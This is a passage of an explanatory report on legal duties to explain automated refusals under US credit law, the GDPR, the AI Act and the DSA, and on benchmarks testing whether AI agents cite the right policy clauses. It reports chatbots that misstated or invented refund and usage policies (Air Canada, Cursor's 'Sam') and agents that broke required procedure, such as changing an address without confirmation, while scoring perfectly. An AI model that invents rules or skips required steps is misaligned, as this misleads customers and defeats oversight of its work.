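Regulation B does require the lender's reasons to be faithful, which the benefits rules do not spell out. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The commentary covers a case like the hidden risk flag. If one negative item in the applicant's record triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that item. A store that refused the kettle customer a store credit card because of her four returns would have to tell her that the returns were a reason.

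A principal factor is still not a rule. The hypothetical lender below awards points for four factors and lends to anyone who scores at least 60.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 24 | 4 |
| Length of residence | 4 | 14 | 10 |
| Age of car | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Income | 22 | 15 | none |
| Total | 53 | 62 | |

Under the commentary, a lender may pick the principal reasons in several ways. One is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. In this case, the largest gap is in length of residence, followed by payment history. The lender can write "length of residence" in the notice, since it need not explain how or why a factor counted against her.

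No clause in the lender's system tells it to refuse applicants for a short residence. With seven more points for payment history, the same applicant would have got the loan despite the short residence. So, unlike a refusal under clause 4.1, this refusal does not commit the lender to refusing the next person who has just moved house. The only rule that all refused applicants fail is the 60-point pass mark, and under Regulation B a lender cannot give that as its reason.

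The choice of principal factor also depends on the comparison group. The commentary equally allows a lender to compare the applicant with everyone who applied. If all applicants averaged 32 points for payment history and 13 for residence, her shortfalls would be 12 and 9, and payment history would come first. Both notices would be accurate, but an applicant who wanted to know what to fix would get different advice from each.

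Giving a reason is harder when a model has hundreds of interacting inputs, and the CFPB issued two circulars about this. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covers complex algorithms. Its main point, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault, is that a lender cannot excuse a missing reason by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) covers the sample form that many lenders use, which lists common reasons to tick. A lender whose real reason is not listed may not tick the nearest one. If an algorithm rejected someone because of their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably break the rule. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shop would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history".

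The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, and LexBlog reported the bureau's position that nobody should rely on or enforce the withdrawn guidance during its further review. However, the circulars only interpreted Regulation B, and the 2023 one stated that it imposed no legal requirements of its own. The requirement to give the factors actually used is in the commentary, and the warning against ticking the closest box is in an appendix to the regulation. The bureau amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026, but the changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination claims based on a policy's effects, the discouragement of applicants, and special lending programmes. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still had the wording on reasons in August 2026. A lender with an opaque model therefore has the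 same duty as before to give the factors it actually used.

An applicant who gets an inadequate notice can sue for damages, but winning does not entitle her to the loan. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) sets a five-year limit for suing.

### Automated decisions in the European Union

Across all sectors, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still make such decisions in some cases, including when a contract requires it or the person has consented. In those two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

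In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what this means in a dispute over a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. The operator refused the contract because an automated credit check found the customer not creditworthy enough. She asked the company that ran the check how it had reached her score, and learned little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found this answer inadequate in 2019, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the decision declined to do so. A second court appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor and the ranges behind those values. He also wanted a list of other scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the company's answer.

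The CJEU chose a different standard. As datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes it, the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result. A bare formula does not meet this standard because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is the outcome of a counterfactual test written for the person concerned. Such an explanation would also have worked in the Idaho case, where a copy of the calculation was inadequate for much the same reason.

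A company cannot refuse to answer simply by invoking trade secrets. If it believes an answer would expose one, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure.

The words "actually applied" make this a duty to explain the decision, like the one in Regulation B. The GDPR does not require a company to cite a clause, and the company could comply fully without showing that any rule justified the refusal.

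Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right for people who are the subject of a decision made using a high-risk AI system. They can ask whoever used the system to explain its role and, in the wording Brandes quotes, "the main elements of the decision taken". These might include a legal provision, but the article does not mention one. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it is probably most useful for decisions that a human makes with a system's help, which Article 22 often does not cover.

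The act's general date of application, 2 August 2026, did not change when legislators amended the act that summer, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains. But Article 86 covers only decisions based on the high-risk systems in Annex III, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for those systems. In December 2026 the right therefore probably exists in law, but people can use it for few or no decisions. Annex III covers access to essential public benefits and, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes, the scoring of people's creditworthiness, except by systems that detect financial fraud. It does not cover shop refunds.

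### Refunds

US federal law, the main EU consumer directives and English contract law contain no general duty to give reasons for refusing a refund. In the EU, however, a platform that deletes a customer's review must give the customer a statement of reasons.

She does have a contract, and if she meets the conditions of clause 4.1, the store owes her the refund whatever it writes in its reply. But the store's first answer hardly binds it. In *College Point Boat Corp. v. United States* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a party sued for breach may ordinarily rely on any legal excuse that existed at the time, even one it did not know about. English courts take a similar approach. This rule is roughly the reverse of *Chenery*, and it would usually let the store drop clause 4.1 in court and argue misuse under clause 4.3.

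American sales law is stricter with the customer. Under section 2-605 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, a buyer who rejects faulty goods without naming the defect can lose the right to rely on that defect if the seller could have fixed it.

Contract law helps her more under clause 4.2, which gives the store discretion. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a party making a discretionary decision under a contract must consider relevant matters and disregard irrelevant ones. An English customer could argue that the store ignored her message of day 28, or relied on returns by a stranger whose account it had merged with hers. But she would have to sue to find out, and the claim would only be for the price of a kettle.

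Consumer law mostly gives customers a right to their money back rather than a right to reasons for a refusal. Someone who buys online in the EU can generally withdraw within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The kettle customer wrote on day 28, which was too late. But if the store never told her about the right to withdraw, the law extends the period by 12 months, and she could return the kettle regardless of clause 4.1. Similarly, if a shop in California does not display its restrictive returns policy, the buyer has 30 days to return the goods for a full refund. Both rules penalise sellers for poor information before the sale, but neither requires them to explain a refusal better afterwards.

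Giving a false reason, however, can be unlawful. EU law prohibits misleading consumers about their rights, including rights to reimbursement, and the US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal made the airline pay after its chatbot misdescribed its refund policy. The kettle refusal would be harder to challenge on this basis because the clause and dates it cites are correct.

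The GDPR may be an EU customer's best tool, and she may not need Article 22. A court might well find that losing the price of a kettle does not affect her significantly enough for that article to apply, although the case about a €10 phone contract suggests that small sums do not rule it out. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of the personal data that the store holds about her, whether a person or a machine made the decision. A risk flag on her account is personal data, so she could obtain it unless the store can show that disclosure would harm someone else's rights. She could then see that four of the returns were not hers and have the record corrected.

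### The duties compared

| Duty | Required content | Remedy for a bad notice |
|---|---|---|
| Due process for US welfare benefits (*Goldberg*) | Reasons, detailed enough to answer. After a hearing, the reasons and the evidence. | A court can block the cut until the agency gives proper notice. |
| Medicaid notice rule, 42 CFR 431.210 | Specific reasons and the specific regulations, or the change in law. | A state hearing. In *K.W.*, an injunction restored the old budgets, with nothing for past losses. |
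| Regulation B (US credit) | The principal factors actually used. No clause, and a reference to policy or a low score is not enough. | Damages, if the applicant sues within five years. No right to the loan. |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. No clause. | A complaint to the data protection authority or a court claim, with compensation for proven harm. Where Article 22 applies, human review of the decision. |
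| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision. Probably little practical effect before 2 December 2027. | A complaint to the national authority that supervises AI systems. |
| Shop refunds | No general duty to give reasons. | A contract claim for the money, or a claim that the store misled the customer. |

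## What happened when platforms had to give a ground for every moderation decision?

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires a platform that removes a user's post to explain why. This duty has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and to the others since February 2024. Platforms have issued billions of explanations, which probably makes the DSA the largest trial so far of a duty to cite a rule. They usually name a rule, but many name one so broad that it could cover almost anything they remove.

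### What a statement must contain

Suppose the kettle customer posts an angry review on a large platform, with a screenshot of her unanswered message. The platform removes the review because the screenshot also shows an employee's phone number, and its rules forbid publishing other people's contact details. Article 17(3) of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) lists what the statement of reasons must tell her:

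- what the platform did, and where relevant for how long and in which countries
- the facts and circumstances it relied on, including, where relevant, whether someone reported the review
- any use of automated means to find the review or decide on it
- the legal or contractual ground, and why the review is illegal or breaks the terms on that ground
- how she can contest the decision

The act uses "ground" for the rule alone and lists the facts separately. In this case, the explanation of why the review breaks the rule is the most useful part. Once the customer knows that the phone number was the problem, she can blank it out and repost the review, or object that the number is the store's public helpline. If the platform cited only its terms of service, she would have to guess whether the problem was the screenshot, the store's name or her language.

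The platform must send the statement by the time the restriction starts, and make it "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". The duty covers demotion, suspended payments and suspended accounts as well as removal. Husovec (2024), in *Principles of the Digital Services Act*, notes that the original proposal covered only removing content or disabling access to it, so a user whose posts were demoted would have received no statement. He adds that platforms may use software to write the statements, and he expects the biggest ones to do so. Platforms don't have to send statements for spam or for removals that an authority orders under the act's procedure.

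The act also lets users appeal. A platform must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and may not let software alone decide them. The user can also go to an independent dispute body, although its decisions do not bind the platform. However, the act has no clear equivalent of the *Chenery* rule, which holds an American agency to the reason it first gave. Under Article 20, a platform must reverse a restriction if a complaint shows that the content is neither illegal nor contrary to its terms. Read literally, this would let the platform drop the rule on contact details and keep the review offline under a different one.

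### The public database

Under Article 24(5), platforms must also send each statement, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission launched in September 2023. Small firms are exempt from this requirement but must still give their users a statement. Brandes reports that the database listed more than 4.7 billion statements on 16 November 2026. The Commission's search page covers only the last six months, so the total since launch is probably higher.

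The submission form has 35 fields. One records whether the platform relied on the law or on its own terms. A platform that relied on its terms names the rule in one text field and explains in another why the content broke it. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), an audit of the database around the 2024 European elections, points out that the form has no predefined values for the rule, so platforms can write what they like. A separate text field for the facts is mandatory.

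Platforms must also assign every statement one of 17 categories. Fourteen name a type of harmful or illegal content, such as violence or scams, and three are residual (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026, *Towards More Granular Reasoning*). The database leaves out the moderated content for privacy reasons, so outsiders cannot check whether a post broke the cited rule.

Brandes compared the form with ten questions that he thinks any record of a decision should answer. The form had room for full answers to four, including who decided and under which rule, and for partial answers to two. It had no field for why the matter was open to doubt, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone could repeat the decision, or how to challenge it. The statement sent to the user must still explain how to appeal, which makes the missing field for challenges less serious. Brandes drew up the questions with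 his own record format in mind, so the score partly reflects his view of what a record is for.

### What the 99.8% figure counts

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed 131 million statements that the largest platforms submitted to the database between 19 and 28 November 2023. It found that 99.8% relied on the platform's own terms and 0.2% on the law.

Later work has sometimes confused this with the use of a catch-all category. Kaushal and colleagues counted the field that records whether a decision rests on the platform's terms or on the law, but Ranucci and colleagues write that over 99.8% of statements cite the residual category for other breaches of a platform's terms. A platform that removes a racist video under its hate-speech rule relies on its terms, yet it can still choose the specific category for illegal or harmful speech. The figure therefore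 shows that platforms prefer to enforce their own rules, but it doesn't measure how specific those rules are. It also reflects shopping more than social media, since Google Shopping alone submitted 52.2% of the statements.

The preference for private rules still matters because a platform can rewrite its terms at any time, and a user who wants to contest a decision needs the version that applied to her post. The form has an optional field for a link to the rule, but platforms left it empty 99.9% of the time.

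Ranucci and colleagues misread that figure, but they found a real flaw in the categories, which anyone can check by reading the form. The category "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions" has subcategories for nudity, age restrictions and goods that the platform does not allow. These overlap with the specific categories for cyber violence, the protection of minors and prohibited products. Anyone who breaks a platform's rule on scams has also broken its terms, so the platform can truthfully choose either category. The form has no rule for choosing between them.

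The categories also fit some rules poorly. Most describe harms, and no specific category covers a marketplace suspending a seller who has not completed an identity check. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes a similar problem with actions against accounts, which platforms filed under "other" because they had no field of their own. Some vague reporting may therefore come from the form's design and not just from platforms' reluctance to explain themselves.

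Ranucci and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-4.1, to sort the rules of 31 services into the categories. The catch-all received 21.4% of the assignments, more than any other category. This result deserves little weight, because when one of the researchers labelled 75 passages by hand, only about three in ten of the model's labels for the specific categories matched (a precision of 0.298). Some percentages in the abstract also differ from those in the tables.

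### One clause for every removal

A category is only a label, so the rule itself has to come from the text fields. Kaushal and colleagues found large differences in what platforms wrote there in November 2023:

| Platform | Rule cited when relying on its terms |
|---|---|
| Facebook | "Sections 3.2" of its terms, every time |
| Instagram | The section "How You Can't Use Instagram", every time |
| TikTok | Harassment and bullying (32.9%), or just "Community Guidelines" (26.1%) |
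| Google Shopping | Promotional overlay on image (37%), personalised advertising about sexual interests (20.8%) |

Google Shopping's reasons were far more useful than Facebook's, even though only Facebook gave a section number. Google Shopping named the specific problem, such as a promotional overlay on a product picture, so the merchant knew what to fix. Facebook cited section 3.2, which covers most ways of misusing the platform, so users couldn't tell from the citation alone what they had done wrong.

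The mandatory field for facts added little. Facebook and Instagram used only two sentences in it, which stated that the content or the account "was determined to violate terms of use". TikTok wrote in 98.5% of its statements that it had acted on its own initiative, which identifies who started the case but gives no facts about the video. When Facebook reported content as illegal, it cited section 3.2 again in the field meant for the law broken. AliExpress showed that a large platform can give specific facts, for example by telling one seller that the brand name selected for a product was wrong.

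In 2025 the German civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte complained about Facebook's practice to the Irish media regulator on behalf of an Irish user. Its *Complaint against Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* attached statements from 13 categories, ranging from violence to intellectual property. Every statement cited section 3.2, and none explained what was wrong with the post. That section forbids anything unlawful, misleading or discriminatory, among much else, and incorporates Facebook's separate rulebooks on advertising, commerce and community standards. According to the complaint, the magazine *Der Spiegel* found that 92.8% of Facebook's statements from the last three months of 2024 gave a general violation of platform rules as the main reason. For Facebook, this is a better guide to catch-all reporting than the 99.8% figure.

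The group argues that Article 17 requires both a rule and an explanation, so citing a precise clause would not be enough on its own. If Facebook removes a satirical video as hate speech, it has to identify the offending part and say why it counts as hate speech. The wording of the act seems to support this. A platform could answer that the act requires only reasonable precision, and that Facebook issues about a million statements a day. But Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, evidently records narrower rules than it cites. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) reproduces figures from Instagram's second transparency report, which lists about 1.5 million removals for hate speech and 1.3 million for bullying and harassment. If Instagram can sort its removals by policy for a report, it could presumably name the policy to each user.

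The complaint's evidence comes from the public database, but Facebook may tell users more in its notices. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte replies that this would also breach the act, because platforms must publish the same statement they send users, minus personal data.

The European Commission acted on a related duty in October 2025, when it announced a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not let users support their appeals with explanations or evidence. Its first fine under the act, €120 million against X that December, concerned verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. The Amsterdam District Court had already ruled in July 2024 that X breached Article 17 by restricting a user's account without giving him clear and specific reasons.

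### Reading 25 statements closely

Brandes examined newer statements from a wider range of platforms. He went through the database's 396 platforms in random order and took one statement for 2 November 2026 from each platform that had one, until he had 25. The platforms sampled included Reddit, Pinterest and Airbnb, as well as national marketplaces and a news site. A language model coded the statements under written rules, and Brandes checked the results.

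In 18 of the 25, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. Fifteen of these repeated the rule or category, described the process, or named no rule. The other three named a narrower rule without identifying what in the item broke it.

Six statements were borderline. For example, one gave "Photo Quality Issue" as the reason for rejecting a photograph, and another said an item was restricted because it contained pre-owned products. Each reason is narrower than the rule cited, but could apply to thousands of other items. A stricter reading accepts only a fact about the particular item, so these six fail and the number of failures rises from 18 to 24. The one statement that passed said a browser extension was removed because it requested two named permissions it did not use.

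The sample is too small to estimate how common vague statements are across billions of entries, and 23 of the 25 statements came from a single day. No independent person repeated the coding. Brandes adopted the stricter reading only after the first 13 statements had been read, so he treats 18 as the main result. Taking one statement per platform also gives a small marketplace the same weight as Pinterest, which helps show the range of practice but not what most users receive.

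Several entries suggest that platforms filled in fields just to get the form accepted. One had "VIDE", French for "empty", in the mandatory field for facts. In another, the platform wrote that its team did not know when the content had appeared and had entered the date of its decision so that the statement would upload.

### Do the statements match what platforms did?

Very large platforms must also publish regular reports with totals for their moderation decisions. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares these reports with 630 million statements from eight social media platforms. The data cover the second half of 2025, after the Commission had introduced common templates to make the two sources easier to compare. The table shows how many millions of restrictions platforms imposed on their own initiative under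 their own terms. YouTube's figures exclude advertising.

| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| YouTube | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | none | 20.87 |

The two sources roughly match for Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest. YouTube reported more than 170 actions for every statement it submitted. X reported nearly 21 million actions and submitted no statements about them, because it sends the database only statements about illegal content.

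Trujillo and colleagues warn that the gaps do not show which source is right. Platforms may count different things or cover slightly different periods in the two sources, and a decision missing from both would not appear in the comparison. The gaps also do not prove that users received no notice. But an outsider who relied on the database alone would miss most of the decisions several platforms made.

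The information on automation is also unreliable, so users cannot depend on it to learn whether a person looked at their post. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their transparency reports but marked no statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues find implausible because X usually acted on the day the content appeared.

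Platforms may also write an entry some time after the decision. According to Sekwenz and colleagues, Instagram's 2024 risk assessment acknowledges that some data in the database come from logs after the event rather than directly from the moderation process. The delay is harmless if the log recorded the rule when the moderator or the software applied it. If the log recorded only the removal, the platform has to work out a reason later, and that reason may be a rationalization.

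Outside researchers have tried using language models to match platforms' vague statements to the most likely passage in their terms. A match can help a user understand the rules, but it identifies a clause that would justify the removal, and the platform may have applied a different one.

### Do specific reasons help users?

In 2018, before the EU passed the DSA, a group of civil society organisations and academics published the Santa Clara Principles, under which a platform should at least tell users which content it removed, which specific clause the content violated, how the platform detected it and how to appeal. Kaushal and colleagues report that most social media platforms now endorse such commitments. The DSA is less strict than the principles about naming the clause, but it also requires platforms to explain why the content violated it.

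The main early evidence on whether explanations work comes from Reddit, where volunteers moderate communities that each have their own rules. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed a sample of 32 million posts and found that users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators, which is encouraging for automated statements. However, the moderators chose when to explain, and they may have done so more often for users who seemed willing to learn and might have improved anyway.

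In a companion survey of 907 Reddit users whose posts had just been removed, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) found that 37% did not understand why. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to say they would post again. Explanations may also benefit onlookers. In *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2024) followed two large Reddit communities for 13 months and found that people who saw explanations given to others became more active than similar users who had not.

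These studies mainly compare giving an explanation with giving none, so they do not isolate the effect of citing a precise clause. The Reddit explanations often taught users the norms of a particular community, so the results do not support notices like "This was a violation of sections 3.2", which teach users nothing. Users may also follow the rules more closely, and feel more fairly treated, after an explanation that was not the real reason for the removal.

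### What a broad ground is worth

A user who receives even a vague statement learns that the platform has acted against her, which she might not discover if it had merely demoted her posts. The statement also starts the period in which she can appeal. And because platforms must publish their statements, outsiders could discover that Facebook gives the same reason for all its decisions.

If a similar duty applied to the online store, the store could add a clause allowing it to refuse "any return that does not comply with this policy" and have its agent cite that clause in every refusal. The citation would be accurate, but the kettle customer would not know whether the problem was the date, the packaging or something on her account. The store could also argue lateness at first and misuse on appeal without breaking a rule against changing grounds, because both arguments fit the clause it cited.

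A duty to name a ground therefore has to specify how narrow the ground must be. For the store, a reasonable standard would be for the agent to cite the narrowest clause whose conditions it applied, along with the recorded fact that met or failed each deciding condition. Trujillo and colleagues recommend making more of the database's fields on grounds mandatory, which would at least stop platforms from leaving them blank. But the entry that read "VIDE" was in a mandatory field, so someone would still have to read what platforms write.

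## Do AI agents cite the right clause?

Citing a specific clause helps the customer only if the clause exists, applies to her case and supports the outcome. Companies' chatbots have already misstated the rules in public, and requiring them to link to the rule would have prevented only some of those mistakes.

### Two chatbots that got the rules wrong

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) decided a small claim for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy did not cover requests made after the trip. Rivers ordered it to pay C$812.02, including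 interest and fees.

The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to the airline's policy, which contradicted the reply. A rule that only required a link would therefore have changed nothing. The airline argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information elsewhere on its website. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

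A stricter requirement, that the chatbot quote the sentence allowing late applications, might have worked. A program could then have searched the linked page for that sentence, and would not have found it. The chatbot could still have quoted a real sentence that did not support its answer, so someone would also have to check the quote against the answer. The airline itself did not meet a similar requirement before the tribunal. It relied on terms in its tariff, which sets out its contract with passengers, but did not supply the text, and Rivers rejected that defence.

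The second mistake involved a rule that did not exist. In April 2025, users of Cursor, a code editor then made by the start-up Anysphere, found that the software logged them out when they switched devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that those who contacted support got an email from "Sam", a bot, calling the logouts "expected behavior" under a new policy. eWeek quotes the supposed rule as "one device per subscription as a core security feature". The company's co-founder, Michael Truell, wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy." The logouts appear to have come from a bug that affected slow connections, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

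Requiring a link to the policy would probably have stopped Sam's email, because the policy did not exist and a program can check for that. It would not have given users the right answer, which was that the software had a fault. An agent that has to cite a clause in every reply also needs a way to report that no clause applies. Otherwise it is likely to cite an irrelevant one.

### Which rules do moderation models cite?

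Both chatbots were answering questions. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) built ModerationBench to test what models cite when they decide cases. They collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and judged by hand which ones were unsafe under Bluesky's policy. They gave AI models a policy of 177 rules, made up of 11 definitions of labels such as "rude" or "threat", 88 principles and guidelines, and 78 details about scope and exceptions. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the 78 details came from Hive, the software that applies some of its labels.

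On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60, the open models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 each had 0.52, GPT-5.6 had 0.41, and Bluesky's own system had 0.22. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged posts that broke the policy) with recall (the share of policy-breaking posts that were flagged), and a perfect score is 1. Only about 27 of the 1,000 posts broke the policy, so a few different decisions would change the scores noticeably.

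The researchers gave the models another 1,000 posts, which Bluesky had already labelled, and asked for a short justification for each and the policy passages that supported it. Of the 177 rules, Gemma 4 never cited 50.3%, Qwen 3.5 never cited 47.5%, and 40.1% were cited by neither model.

These figures are not error rates. About half of the rules are general principles and guidelines, which a moderator can leave uncited without misapplying the policy, and some of the others may not have applied to any of the posts. The human labels record the type of harm in a post, not the rule that covers it, so they cannot show whether a citation was right. The researchers also asked for the passages after the decision, as support for it, so the passages may not have influenced it.

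The citations are more informative where two models disagree. Majumdar and colleagues ranked the rules by how often each model cited them, then measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 would mean the same order. For Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, the correlation was 0.82 on posts they labelled the same way and 0.58 on posts they labelled differently. For Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5, it fell from 0.87 to 0.48. When Gemma 4 labelled a post rude and Qwen 3.5 considered it safe, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 cited the exceptions.

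If a platform used Gemma 4 to remove such a post, the user would get a notice citing a real and relevant rule, but she wouldn't learn from it that another model had found an exception. Either model may be right, and some of the policy may be ambiguous enough to allow both readings. But if models can find a relevant rule for either outcome, citing one is weak evidence that the decision was correct.

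### How rules fit together

An agent that reads only clause 4.1 of the store's policy will refuse the kettle refund. To decide correctly, it must recognize that clause 4.2 can override clause 4.1 and that it may need more facts. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both skills in *RuleSafe-VL*. They extracted 93 small rules and 92 relations between them from the published policies of platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. For example, an exception for posts that condemn sexual violence overrides the ban on depicting it. Other rules apply only if a further condition holds, such as a ban on violent images that covers only posts celebrating the violence.

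The researchers labelled 2,166 cases, each with an image and some text, and tested ten models on them. One task gave the model a policy statement and its component rules and asked how the rules related to each other. The best model scored 64.8 out of 100, and some models designed for safety work scored below 7. Another task asked whether the facts settled the case or the model needed more context, such as the purpose of the post or whether its audience included children. The best score was 64.5, compared with about 50 for random guessing. Giving the models explicit rules, or prompting them to reason, did not consistently help.

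Lu and colleagues deliberately included cases with missing context, so these scores do not measure how often a platform's decisions go wrong. But they suggest that a model can recognise each rule and still misjudge which one prevails. In the kettle case, the log may not show whether the customer was waiting for an answer before posting the kettle. A careful agent would ask her, but one that did not notice the gap would refuse and cite clause 4.1 in a notice that looked complete.

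### Right verdicts with the wrong clauses

Unlike ModerationBench, *InsLogicBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has an answer key for citations. It contains 2,621 invented insurance claims generated from 110 Chinese-language policies. The model receives the full policy and the claim, and must approve or deny the claim, cite the relevant clauses and explain how they apply. Three experts with underwriting experience checked 200 of the cases and found the official verdict properly supported in 94.5% of them.

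DeepSeek-R1 did best of the eight models, with the right verdict in 82% of cases, but denying every claim would have been right in 66%. It also had the best citation score, an F1 of 0.66.

GPT-5.1 cited 84% of the clauses it should have, but only 40% of the clauses it cited were relevant. If a notice lists ten clauses and six are irrelevant, the customer has to guess which to contest, much as she would if it cited a catch-all clause. Other models cited fewer irrelevant clauses but missed more of the necessary ones.

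The table shows the results by type of claim. "Explanation" is the share of the reference answer's points that the model's explanation covered.

| Claim | Correct verdict | DeepSeek-R1: verdict | DeepSeek-R1: explanation | GPT-5.1: verdict | GPT-5.1: explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the conditions, no exclusion applies | Approve | 88% | 81% | 93% | 92% |
| Fails a condition | Deny | 71% | 73% | 64% | 85% |
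| Meets the conditions, but an exclusion applies | Deny | 82% | 66% | 71% | 81% |
| Fails a condition, and an exclusion applies | Deny | 85% | 57% | 78% | 71% |

Both models made more mistakes on claims they should have denied. In one example, a policy defined blindness as corrected vision below 0.02 or a visual field of less than 5 degrees. The claimant had vision of 0.03 and a field of 10 degrees, so the claim failed on both measures. The model cited the general definition of total disability, ignored the thresholds and approved the claim. Such errors cost the insurer money, but complaints are unlikely to reveal them, because a customer who gets paid has no reason to check the citation.

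The explanations in the last row are the worst, although the verdicts are fairly accurate. Liu and colleagues think the models probably found one sufficient reason to deny the claim and stopped looking for others. One reason justifies the denial, but if the customer defeats it on appeal, the insurer still has another, as the store did when it switched to clause 4.3.

The eight models' accuracy also fell by 12% to 19% when a case involved an exception to an exclusion. For example, an insurer may refuse a claim that the customer reported late, unless the insurer already knew about the accident.

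Real claims are probably harder, because the invented ones state every necessary fact. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. The grading also has a weakness, because the panel of three models that judged whether each citation matched the answer key came from the eight under test. Their grades correlated well with those of human experts on a sample of 200 answers (0.86), but model graders have done worse elsewhere. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the entrance exam for the Polish tribunal that hears disputes over public contracts. The models did well on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written judgment, partly because they cited legal provisions incorrectly. The marks that other models gave these answers often differed from the official examiners' marks.

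### Tests that score only the outcome

Some of the most widely used tests of customer-service agents don't assess citations. In τ³-Banking, a successor to τ-bench, the agent has to find the relevant rules in a large collection of documents and then take several steps in a bank's software. In early December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, ahead of Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. Sierra, which developed the test, had earlier put the room for improvement at about 63 percentage points, which implies a best score of about 37% at the time.

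Agents do better on the older airline tasks, where they receive the policy with their instructions. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists one agent with 83.1% accuracy. The banking tasks may be harder partly because agents have to search for the right rule, although the two tests differ in other ways too. The "clean" version leaves out 24 of the original 50 tasks, which, according to Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, have known faults such as wrong answers in the key or contradictions in the policy.

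A passing score does not show that the agent had the right grounds. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that each task in τ², the version before τ³, requires the agent either to change the database or to refuse. The scoring checks the final state of the database, which a refusal leaves unchanged. According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the scoring also checks whether the agent told airline customers certain facts, and some retail tasks include checks on the conversation. If the kettle case were a task of this kind, with no check on the agent's words, an agent could get full marks for refusing under clause 4.1, clause 4.3 or a clause it had made up.

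Agents also pass these tests without following the required procedure. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one breach of procedure in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model. Some breaches seem minor, such as adding two prices without the required calculator. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* found breaches that could matter more to a customer. In two perfect-scoring runs, the agent changed an address without first getting the customer's confirmation.

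### Five kinds of citation error

The mistakes in these incidents and tests fall into five groups, though some cases could fit more than one. The table illustrates each group with the kettle refund.

| Error | Example | Could the customer spot it from the notice? |
|---|---|---|
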